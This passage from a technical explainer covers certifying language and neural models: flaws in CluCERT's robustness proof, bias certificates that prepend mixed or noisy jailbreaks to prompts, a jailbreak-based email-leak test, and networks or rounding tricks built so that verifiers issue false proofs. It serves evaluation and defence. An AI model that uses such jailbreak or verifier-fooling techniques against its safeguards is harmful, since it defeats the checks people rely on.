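4. The language model under test answers for each remaining copy.
5. The program abstains if the two leading answers are too close. Otherwise, it computes a radius from the vote.

Steps 2 and 3 are meant to remove noise. A text full of blanks is unnatural for a language model, so an earlier method, SelfDenoise, has a language model fill the blanks. CluCERT instead uses ready-made synonyms, which are faster to produce, and clustering to remove copies whose meaning has drifted. Wang and colleagues estimate that this makes CluCERT 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise.

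The experiments tested GPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples each from SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The table gives the average number of words that, according to each method, can change without affecting the model's output. All the methods worked on the shortened texts.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
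| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Clustering accounts for only 0.07 to 0.13 of a word. In separate tests on the open model Vicuna, CluCERT also lowered the success rate of two attack programs. One of them, TextBugger, succeeded on 41.3% of SST-2 examples against CluCERT, 44.6% against SelfDenoise and 52.3% against RanMASK.

The mathematics results give a reason to doubt the radii. The theorem behind the radii covers any replacement of up to d words, whether or not the new words are synonyms. A valid radius of one would therefore mean that GPT-3.5 gives the same answer when someone changes "12 apples" to "13 apples", whereas a model that solves the problem correctly should change its answer.

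### Why the proof does not survive the filtering

The masking bound assumes that a copy is unaffected whenever the changed words are hidden. This is true if the program leaves blanks or fills them using only the visible words. But CluCERT fills each position with a synonym of the word that was there. If an attacker replaces "good" with "awful", a copy of the original may contain "fine" at that position, while the matching copy of the new text contains "dreadful". Wang and colleagues' proof nevertheless treats the two copies as identical. In the 20-word example, one change could affect every copy instead of 20% of them. A valid bound would have to measure how much the synonym lists overlap, as SAFER's does.

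Clustering also invalidates the proof on its own, even with plain masking. Suppose 1,000 copies of a review fall into two clusters, and the classifier labels every copy in the first positive and every copy in the second negative. The attacker changes one word, which moves 100 copies from the first cluster to the second, well within the limit of about 200 copies that one change can affect.

| | Original text | One word changed |
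|---|---|---|
| Positive cluster | 550 copies | 450 copies |
| Negative cluster | 450 copies | 550 copies |
| Positive share of all copies | 55% | 45% |
| Positive share of the largest cluster | 100% | 0% |

With the unfiltered vote, the program would correctly issue no certificate, because 0.55 − 0.20 is below 0.5. The filtered vote for the original text is unanimous, so the same formula would certify two changes, even though one change is enough to reverse the answer.

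Wang and colleagues' theorem about clustering does not rule this out. It assumes that filtering raises the share of the winning answer, and shows that a higher share gives a larger radius if the old limit on the shift still applies. But that limit was for a vote over all the copies. Which copies survive the filter depends on the whole set, which an attacker can influence. The Clopper-Pearson interval has a related problem, because it assumes independent samples, and copies chosen for their similarity to one another are not independent.

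A filter can preserve the proof if it applies a fixed rule to each masked copy separately and the rejected copies still count in the total. Suppose the classifier labels 580 of 1,000 copies positive and 20 negative, and the filter rejects the other 400. Ignoring sampling error, changing one word can lower the positive share from 0.58 to 0.38 and raise the negative share from 0.02 to 0.22, which leaves positive ahead. Changing two words could reverse the result. Dividing by only the 600 remaining copies would give a positive share of about 0.97 and wrongly suggest that two changes are safe.

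The shortening step limits the guarantee further. The radius counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text. Changing one word in the full text may alter the language model's ranking, so that the shortening step keeps several different words. CluCERT also uses RanMASK's shortcut of replacing an unknown worst-case factor with the observed vote share. Its radii are therefore best read as estimates of robustness rather than proved limits.

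### Using a certified vote

Even a sound certificate of this kind applies to the voting procedure, not to the underlying model. If a company certifies a text with 80% of the words masked and then sends the full text to the model once, it has no guarantee about the answer. To keep the guarantee, it has to deploy the vote, with the same masking rate and new randomly masked copies of each input.

The certificate applies to a vote over all possible copies, but a deployed system votes over a sample of them. When the full vote is close, the wrong label can win in the sample by chance. The usual safeguard is to abstain unless the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 copies and a 5% significance level, the system abstains at 520 to 480 but not at 540 to 460.

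An attacker may still be able to make the system abstain. In the 20-word example, changing two words can reduce the positive share to 0.569 without reversing the majority. With 1,000 copies, the system would still return "positive" more than 99% of the time, but with 100 copies it would abstain about three times in four. Users need a plan for texts on which the system abstains and for texts it answers but cannot certify.

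The chance of error applies to each text separately. At α = 0.05, the level used for RanMASK and CluCERT, a company that runs the procedure on 1,000 texts should allow for up to 50 wrong certificates on average. Lowering α to 0.001 reduces this to one and shrinks the certified radius only slightly, as the masking example showed.

The number of queries is a larger computational burden. RanMASK runs the classifier 6,000 times to certify one text, using 1,000 runs to find the winning label and 5,000 to estimate its share of the votes. It uses separate samples because reusing the votes that selected the winner would tend to overstate its share. AdaptDel needs 5,000 runs and Text-CRS just over 100,000. With a large language model, thousands of queries per text may be practical for an audit of a few hundred examples but not for every message a service receives.

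## Certifying bias in language models that write free text

Word substitutions can also test fairness. An auditor writes two prompts that differ only in a term for sex, race or another protected attribute, such as "a male engineer" and "a female engineer", and compares the model's answers. This applies the simplest definition of individual fairness to text instead of tables, but a language model that writes free text doesn't output a label to compare. Its replies to the two prompts will almost always differ in wording, but so will two replies to the same prompt, because these models usually choose each word partly at random.

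### Why worst-case bounds give way to probabilities

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) presented the first certificates for this problem in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. They call prompts that differ only in the protected attribute "counterfactual". Their certificates bound the probability that the model's replies to a randomly drawn pair of counterfactual prompts are free of bias, but do not cover the worst case.

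One reason is that the developers of models such as GPT-4 only let outsiders send queries, while the methods that bound a network's outputs need its weights. Even with the weights, these methods would give bounds too loose to use on models this large. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems. But as the first version of the paper, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), points out, the guarantee from smoothing applies to the smoothed model, which takes orders of magnitude more computation to run than the original.

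The other reason is that an auditor would learn little from a worst-case verdict. There are roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of up to 2,000 tokens, and Chaudhary and colleagues expect every model to give a biased reply to some of them. A perfect verifier would then reject every model, whether it fails on one prompt in a million or one in three.

### Random prefixes and a judge

The certificate for one pair of prompts takes five steps:

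1. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of both prompts.
2. Send the two prompts to the model separately.
3. Pass both replies to a judge, a program that labels the pair biased or unbiased.
4. Repeat with new prefixes until there are 50 samples, and count the unbiased ones.
5. Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the true rate of unbiased outcomes.

The protected attribute must be irrelevant to the request. Chaudhary and colleagues exclude questions such as how to prepare for becoming a parent, where different answers for different people may be appropriate.

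The prefixes come from three distributions. In the first, each prefix is 100 random tokens. The second starts from a published jailbreak, a text that people wrote to get around a model's safety training, and randomly mixes in instructions from another jailbreak. The third adds a little random noise to the vectors that represent the jailbreak inside the model, so it works only on models with open weights.

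Suppose all 50 samples are unbiased. If the true unbiased rate were p, the chance of this result would be p⁵⁰. This equals 5% at p = 0.942, which is therefore the one-sided 95% lower bound. Chaudhary and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% for each end, so their lower bound would be 0.929. One biased sample among the 50 would reduce the one-sided bound to 0.909. Raising the one-sided bound to 0.99 would take 299 samples, all unbiased.

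The bound of 0.942 applies only to that pair of prompts, that distribution of prefixes and that judge. It also does not rule out rare failures. If one prefix in 1,000 always produces a biased reply, 50 random samples will miss it about 95% of the time, but anyone who finds that prefix can use it in every conversation.

### Results by model

Chaudhary and colleagues took 250 unfinished sentences about professions from the BOLD dataset and made a male and a female version of each. The table gives the rate of unbiased outcomes without a prefix, then the average interval over the 250 pairs for each kind of prefix.

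| Model | No prefix | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks | Jailbreak with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93–1.0 | 0.92–1.0 | not tested |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.8% | 0.93–1.0 | 0.91–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.9% | 0.93–1.0 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.73–0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.80–0.96 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.60–0.83 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.44–0.67 | not tested |
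| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.30–0.52 |

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date, but they show how much a certificate depends on the chosen prompts. Mistral looks as good as any other model with random tokens, but more than half of its replies to the same 250 pairs are biased with mixed jailbreaks. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats ordinary users should sample from the prompts those users send, and Chaudhary and colleagues encourage developers to define their own distributions.

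The random-token column cannot rank the models, because 0.93 is the highest lower bound that 50 samples can give. The mixed jailbreaks were more informative. When Chaudhary and colleagues put the unmodified jailbreak before GPT-4's prompts, 99.9% of the outcomes were unbiased, but with random variations of it the average interval was 0.80 to 0.96. A test with one fixed attack would have missed this bias. The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed, since an average lower bound of 0.80 could come from mild bias on every prompt or from severe bias on a few.

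Refusals count as unbiased responses. On a second set of 48 pairs, which ask whether the model agrees with a stereotype about black or white people, GPT-4 had an average interval of 0.93 to 1.0 with mixed jailbreaks. In several such cases, including this one, Chaudhary and colleagues found that the model had declined to answer. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect certificate, just as a network that gives everyone the same decision passes every test of individual fairness. The share of refusals should therefore be reported with the bound.

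### What the judge misses

For the sentences about professions, the judge is a classifier that scores how favourably a text describes a person. It flags a pair if the two scores are more than 0.85 apart, or if either reply alone exceeds that threshold. To check it, Chaudhary and colleagues had three people label each of 490 pairs of replies and took the majority label. The judge matched the majority label on 76% of the pairs. When it flagged a pair, people agreed 93% of the time, but it flagged only half of the pairs that people considered biased. These figures imply that people called about 45% of the pairs biased, while the judge flagged about 24%.

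Biased pairs that the judge misses make the lower bound on the unbiased rate too high. In the example with 50 unbiased outcomes, the judge would flag at most 5.8% of pairs, with 95% confidence. If it detects only half of the biased pairs, up to 11.6% may be biased, and the lower bound drops from 0.942 to 0.884. If it detects only a fifth, the bound drops to 0.71. The 50% detection rate is an estimate from one sample of replies and may not hold for other models or prompts.

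Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are probably too high for this reason. They also suggest that combining many observations often reduces the effect of the judge's errors, but this works only when the errors cancel each other out. A judge that never flagged anything would give a lower bound of 0.997 after 1,000 samples, however biased the model was.

The judge for the stereotype questions is simpler. It looks for phrases such as "I agree" and flags a set of replies if the model agrees with the stereotype for some groups but not for all, so a model that agrees with it for every group passes.

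### Bias or sensitivity to any rewording

The stereotype judge can also make the opposite mistake and flag bias in a model that ignores race completely. Suppose a model agrees with a stereotype in 10% of its replies, whichever group the prompt names. In 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs, one reply will agree and the other will not. With enough samples, the certificate would put the unbiased rate near 0.82. With three groups, the judge would flag 27% of the sets for the same model.

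Chaudhary and colleagues saw a similar drop for Mistral when they added prompts about Asian people. With the noisy jailbreak, the average interval fell from 0.46–0.73 to 0.20–0.46, and they attribute part of the drop to how the judge works.

The auditor could expose the problem by running the same procedure, as a control, on two prompts that name the same group. In the example, the judge would flag 18% of those pairs too. Chaudhary and colleagues compared their certificates with results for prompts with no prefix and prompts with an unmodified jailbreak. Those comparisons measure the effect of the prefix but not of changing the group.

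Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, make this objection to counterfactual prompting in general. Swapping a patient's gender also changes the text, and language models are sensitive to small changes of any kind. They gave 919 medical exam questions to DeepSeek-R1 and swapped the patient's gender in each. The answer changed in 14.9% of cases, compared with 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The difference of about seven questions is not statistically significant.

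For a fair comparison, they have a language model write paraphrases that change about the same share of tokens as the gender swap. They measure how far each edit shifts the model's probabilities for the possible answers, and test whether the gender swap shifts them more on average than the paraphrases do. Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than counting changed answers because it detects, for example, a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, even though the answer stays the same.

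Yang and colleagues used this method to revisit a study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six if each test used the common 5% threshold. But the method detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

That result depended partly on looking at the direction of the changes. Suppose paraphrases change 14% of answers, half towards more treatment and half towards less. A gender swap might also change 14%, but always towards less treatment for women, so only the swap disadvantages a group. Yang and colleagues therefore also estimate the average signed effect. In this example, it would be zero for the paraphrases and clearly negative for women under the gender swap.

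The paraphrase baseline helps explain why an answer changed, but it does not make the change acceptable. A diagnosis that changes with the patient's gender violates individual fairness even if a paraphrase would also have changed it. If a model's answers change as often with paraphrasing as with gender, the model may need to become more stable in general, and a correction aimed at gender might leave most of the problem in place.

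### Lumos: specifications as programs

The certificates depend on so many choices that an auditor needs a precise record of them. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for recording these choices. A Lumos program specifies the allowed chance of error, the number of samples and the method for computing the interval. It also specifies how to draw one random case, usually by picking connected items from a graph, how to turn that case into prompts, and which judge to apply to the replies.

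The bias specification becomes a short program that builds a random prefix, attaches it to two sentences that differ only in whether the engineer is male or female, and passes the model's two replies to the judge. The program specifies 1,000 samples instead of 50, which would raise the highest possible lower bound from 0.929 to 0.996. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues did not compute new bias certificates with it and refer readers to the earlier results.

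The interval is valid only if the samples are independent and all come from the same distribution. Lumos ensures this for the prompts it draws, but cannot enforce it on outside programs. The judge must not remember earlier cases, so a language model serving as judge needs a new session for each one. Both the judge and the model under test must also behave the same way throughout the sampling. If a developer updates the model under test partway through, the interval describes neither version.

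The new findings concern driving and privacy, but both are relevant to bias. In one test, Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, was asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road. The interval for correct answers was 0.78 to 0.88 in good weather and 0.03 to 0.10 in heavy rain. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues call this a critical safety failure. But in the reply they print, the model advises against turning because visibility is poor, which is overcautious rather than reckless. The judge checked only for the expected answer "yes", so the certificate cannot distinguish between these two kinds of error.

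The privacy test checked whether a model would reveal an email address when a jailbreak preceded the request. With one reply per prompt, the interval for the probability of keeping the address private was 0.94 to 0.99 for both models tested. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues then used the tool Beaver, which bounds the probability of a leak over all possible replies to a prompt. For Qwen3 4B, the average interval fell to 0.52 to 0.76, so the average chance of a leak was at least 24%.

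They attribute the gap to the settings used to generate text. The single replies reflect only the default settings, while Beaver also covers replies that those settings would rarely or never produce. Beaver requires a property that a partial reply can permanently violate, such as a ban on printing private addresses, but bias often depends on the whole text and on a comparison with a second one. So for now, a bias certificate covers only the settings used in the test. This may matter less than the privacy result suggests, since varying two of these settings in the earlier study changed Mistral's average bounds only slightly.

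### COFT: changing how the model picks words

A certificate of this kind measures a model but does not improve it. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, try to reduce bias while the model is writing, without retraining it. Their method makes a second copy of the prompt in which neutral blanks replace the sensitive words. At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once for each prompt, and COFT blends the scores:

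blended score = (1 − λ) × score with the original prompt + λ × score with the masked prompt

Suppose that, for a prompt about a woman, the model gives "assistant" four times the probability of "manager", but with the masked prompt it gives them equal probability. The ratio falls from 4 to 2 at λ = 0.5 and to 1 at λ = 1.

COFT then removes every token whose probability is below a threshold in either the blended or the masked version. It uses calibration texts to set the threshold so that the true next token passes with probability at least 1 − α. This method, called conformal prediction, assumes nothing about how the model works, but it does require the calibration texts and new texts to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution.

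The guarantee holds only on average across texts. With α = 0.10, the true token might pass 95% of the time in texts about men and 85% in texts about women, if the two are equally common. The guarantee also covers only one token at a time. Extending it to a whole reply means adding up the failure probabilities of the individual tokens, so at α = 0.10 the guaranteed probability falls to zero after ten tokens. Replies in the experiments could be up to 256 tokens long, and a 90% guarantee over that length would require an α of about 0.0004.

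COFT's guarantee ensures that the filter rarely removes the true next token, but it does not limit bias. A filter that removed nothing would satisfy the guarantee. If the true token in a calibration text is a stereotype, keeping that token helps to meet it. When no token passes the threshold, COFT picks the most likely one, and the paper's statements about filtered tokens do not apply to that choice.

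The evidence that COFT reduces bias comes from benchmarks. For Llama 2 13B, the rate of biased answers on a set of questions about social groups fell from 0.27 to 0.14. Accuracy on four reasoning tasks fell by at most 0.4 percentage points, and text generation slowed by about 10%. Blending reduced bias more than filtering did. On a combined bias score for six datasets, where lower is better, blending alone scored 0.149, filtering alone 0.171, and both together 0.129.

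Setting λ = 1 would give a much stronger guarantee without any calibration, because the model would write from the masked prompt alone. Two prompts that become identical after masking would then have exactly the same distribution of replies. This is equivalent to giving a classifier the same protected attribute for everyone. Fayyazi and colleagues instead chose a λ of about 0.6 in the sweep they present, so the original words still have some influence. Masking also misses any proxy that nobody has marked as sensitive, such as a first name, and it removes information that some questions need.

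### Training for counterfactual invariance

A model can be trained toward the same goal and still use the attribute where it matters. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. They found that standard reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce replies that a reward model scores highly, improved the replies overall but widened the differences between groups. Part of the problem was the reward model they used, which gave the same reply a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person.

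For pairs where the attribute should not matter, one of their methods adds a penalty on the gap between the average rewards:

½ × (average reward for prompt A − average reward for prompt B)²

The reward model treats the two prompts differently, so a refined version swaps words such as "he" and "she" where necessary, then scores both sets of replies under the same prompt. Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduce the differences between groups and preserve the quality of the replies.

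Even a penalty of zero would not guarantee equal treatment. If every reply to women earns 5 points, while half the replies to men earn 0 and half earn 10, both groups average 5. Replies can also earn the same reward while giving different advice, such as recommending nursing to women and engineering to men in equally helpful terms. The penalty also applies only to the training pairs, so it does not limit what the model does with a new prompt.

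An auditor can still certify the trained model by sampling new pairs, using a judge that compares the advice itself, and including a control group of paraphrases. The judge should not be the reward model used in training, because the trained model may have learned to score well on it without treating people more equally.

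## Checking a certificate before relying on it

A bank may receive a proof that its credit network treats men and women alike but have no practical way to redo the proof. Even if the property is well chosen and the mathematics is correct, the proof may not hold for the system that makes the decisions. Computers round numbers that are exact in the proof, verifiers have bugs, and the bank may be running a different version of the network.

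### Rounding errors

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits computes 1000 + 1 − 1000 as 0, because it rounds 1001 to 1000, but computes 1000 − 1000 + 1 as 1.

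Rounding can change a verdict about fairness. In exact arithmetic, the hiring network of Kim and colleagues outputs 0 for the man with an interview score of 1 and no experience, so it rejects him, but it does not reject the matching woman. With 64-bit numbers and rounding after every operation, his output is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the network hires him. With 32-bit numbers, his output is 0 again and the network rejects him.

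Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, deliberately searched for such cases. They took 64 images that an exact verifier, MIPVerify, had proved robust and dimmed each one until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They then found the allowed variant closest to changing the label and added tiny random changes to it. They tested each image on five common implementations of the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an allowed image that changed the label, although the verifier had proved that none existed. The implementation with the fastest convolution method, which also rounds less accurately, failed for 32 of the 64 images, and the most reliable one failed for eight.

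Loose bounds give some protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits in this test but for none of the dimmed versions. However, Jia and Rinard could also fool CROWN when they could choose the network's weights. They warn against creating a safety margin by proving a property for a slightly larger perturbation set than needed, because rounding errors can exceed any such margin.

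The danger depends heavily on who built the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and whose code comes with a formal proof of correctness. It certifies an input if

margin > L × ε

where the margin is the gap between the top score and another class's score, and L limits how fast that gap can change. For three normally trained image networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard radii, a search around the certified test images found none.

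Murray then modified the networks by adding large constants, which almost cancel out in exact arithmetic but increase the rounding errors about a millionfold. The network for handwritten digits still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two networks, the search found 204 and 370 false certificates. A reviewer should therefore worry more about rounding when the network comes from a supplier who would benefit from a false certificate.

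*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for a wider range of tools, including versions of CROWN. The researchers built networks that behave differently depending on the numerical precision or the order of operations, and every verifier they tested missed some of the harmful behaviour. They argue that a sound proof must account for the system that will run the network. This is especially hard when the order of operations varies from run to run, as it can when a computer adds numbers in parallel.

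Murray's remedy is to add a term E to the test:

margin > L × ε + E

The extra term E bounds the effect of rounding at every allowed input. For handwritten digits, including E lowered the share of test images both certified and correctly classified only from 95.40% to 95.17%. For CIFAR-10, the share fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% when Murray used 64-bit runs to measure the rounding errors more closely. On tabular data from particle physics, the certified share was about 82.5% without E and fell by 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points with it, depending on the network's width. Each check took a few milliseconds. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified nothing on any network.

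### Bugs in verifiers

A bug in a verifier can produce a false proof even without rounding errors. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests for such bugs with 26 small networks trained with planted counterexamples. The training made each network misclassify chosen inputs by a tiny margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. The final benchmark has 206 counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. Each one disproves a robustness property, so a verifier that claims to have proved that property must be wrong.

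Three of the four verifiers they tested made such claims. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all ten false properties on two networks with average pooling, a step that replaces each small patch of an image by its average. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which wrongly treated neighbouring patches as never overlapping. The library's developers have since fixed the bug, but agreement between two verifiers is still weak evidence if they share code.

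The third was the 2023 version of Marabou, which reported proofs of 29 false properties, 19 of them on small vision transformers. It had also reported a 100% success rate on a transformer benchmark in that year's competition, but that result later turned out to be unsound. The 2024 version made no such errors on the networks it supported, but it did not support transformers.

The competition now includes tests of this kind. In 2025 every SoundnessBench problem had a counterexample, so a verifier that claimed to prove one probably had a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note. Another benchmark consists of 100 verification problems converted from logical formulas with known answers. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on that benchmark and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, gave one.

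In the 2026 main track, NeuralSAT had 94 answers marked wrong, 86 of them on the text benchmark safeNLP. The count for nnenum was 58, with 54 on safeNLP, and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts include missing counterexamples, so they do not show how many of the answers were false proofs. Vibecheck and PyRAT, which came second and third, had no wrong answers.

For most problems, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed. Until 2026, the organisers also accepted counterexamples that violated the input limits within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. The input must now satisfy the limits exactly.

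A reviewer can use these methods too, starting by running the network on each reported counterexample. To test the verifier itself, the reviewer can have it try to prove a property known to be false, preferably on a network with the same types of layer.

### Proofs that another program can check

A mature verifier is a large program, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving one correct directly as close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it.

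The two-input network that earlier illustrated the bounding methods shows what such a proof contains. Proving that its output y is at least −0.7 took two splits, which gave three cases. In one of them, both hidden neurons are active and

0.2x₁ + y = 1

A counterexample would also need x₁ ≤ 8 and y < −0.7. Multiplying the first inequality by 0.2 and adding the second gives 0.2x₁ + y < 0.9, which contradicts the equation. The verifier only has to record the multipliers, 0.2 and 1, for a checker to repeat this calculation. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

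The full proof is a tree with one such contradiction at the end of every branch. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the checker first confirms that the tree starts from the right network and property. It then follows each branch, updates the bounds after every split and confirms that each derived bound follows from a permitted rule. If rounding errors invalidate the contradiction at the end of a branch, the check fails and the user gets a warning. A slower solver with exact arithmetic can then redo only that branch.

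Checking one contradiction is fast, taking time proportional to the size of the constraints, according to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025). The difficulty is the number of branches, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). A proof of the collision-avoidance property that took Reluplex 1.5 million splits would need about as many contradictions. Storing a proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network, so researchers are looking for ways to shorten proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents one such method and reports only a handful of attempts so far to make verifiers produce proofs at all.

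The checker must be reliable too. Marabou can produce proofs, but its built-in checker is a C++ program that rounds numbers, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a language with a built-in theorem prover. The replacement comes with formal proofs that it works correctly, including a proof of the Farkas lemma. An earlier version, in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), used exact arithmetic and let users skip parts of the proof to save time, which left those parts unverified.

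*TorchLean* (2026) addresses a different risk, that the verifier and the running system interpret the same network file differently. It defines the network once in the proof assistant Lean and uses that definition both to run the network and to check the bounds.

These tools are not yet standard. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs from every competitor as a longer-term goal, so in 2026 a reviewer may well receive a verdict without a proof. Certificates based on random sampling have no equivalent of these proof trees, but a reviewer can repeat the sampling with new random inputs, which takes about as much computation as the original certificate.

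### Changes between certification and use

A proof applies to one set of weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the owner has to verify the network again, even if its accuracy stays the same. Pruning also requires a new proof unless the verifier checked the pruned version, as Biswas and Rajan's tool Fairify does after heuristic pruning. A reviewer can confirm that the certified and deployed files are identical by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the files. A smoothed classifier's certificate covers only the vote over altered copies of the input.

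Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, also creates a new network. One option is to verify the quantised version directly. Jia and Rinard point out that this can also remove the rounding problem if the verifier and the deployed system round in exactly the same way. Another option is differential verification, which Murray describes as bounding how far the outputs of two versions of a network can differ over a region. If every score in a certified region is at least 0.3 from the decision threshold and quantisation changes no score by more than 0.1, the labels stay the same.

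Preprocessing can also undo a guarantee. Suppose a lender fills in missing incomes with the average for the applicant's sex. Two applicants who differ only in sex and both left income blank then reach the network with different incomes. The network may be provably fair to people with equal incomes and still treat these two differently. To rule this out, the proof must cover the whole process from the application form to the decision.

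A similar gap can arise in text models during tokenisation, which splits text into the units the model reads. A certificate may hold only if a substitution leaves the number of units unchanged. If the tokeniser keeps "film" whole but splits its substitute into two units, the new text falls outside the certified set. The reviewer should therefore check that the verifier and the deployed system use the same tokeniser, and that the certificate covers substitutions that change the number of units.

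### What a certificate should state

A certificate may also prove a different property from the one the law requires. For instance, a proof of individual fairness cannot show that an employer meets the "80% rule" on approval rates. The safeNLP paper cites EU legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when asked, and argues that developers should support this with formal guarantees where possible. A proof that a classifier recognises a set of such questions supports only part of that duty, because the chatbot must also answer them correctly.

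A reviewer needs at least the information in this table to judge what a certificate covers. The right-hand column gives that information for α,β-CROWN's 2026 result on safeNLP.

| What to state | safeNLP result |
|---|---|
| Property | the network assigns every point in a given box to the positive class |
| Input set | 1,080 randomly selected boxes in a 30-dimensional space, each drawn around the vectors of edited versions of one question |
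| Model version | two networks with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, one for robot questions and one for medical questions |
| Tool and settings | the competition version of α,β-CROWN, with 20 seconds per box |
| Certified | 418 boxes (38.7%) |
| Falsified | 662 boxes (61.3%) |
| Undecided | none |
| Confidence level | not applicable, because the method does not rely on sampling |

Vibecheck produced the same totals, which makes a bug less likely. But Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, so none of the 418 proofs is guaranteed to hold once the network rounds its numbers.

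The proofs also leave out Sentence-BERT, the model that turns each question into a vector. If a developer replaced it with a newer version, the same questions would have different vectors, and the existing proofs might no longer cover them. Because of the embedding gap, even the current boxes may miss many of the ways real users phrase these questions.

A fairness certificate also needs an entry for whether its percentages are shares of all possible inputs or of real people. A certificate based on sampling should include the number of samples and the distribution they came from alongside its confidence level.
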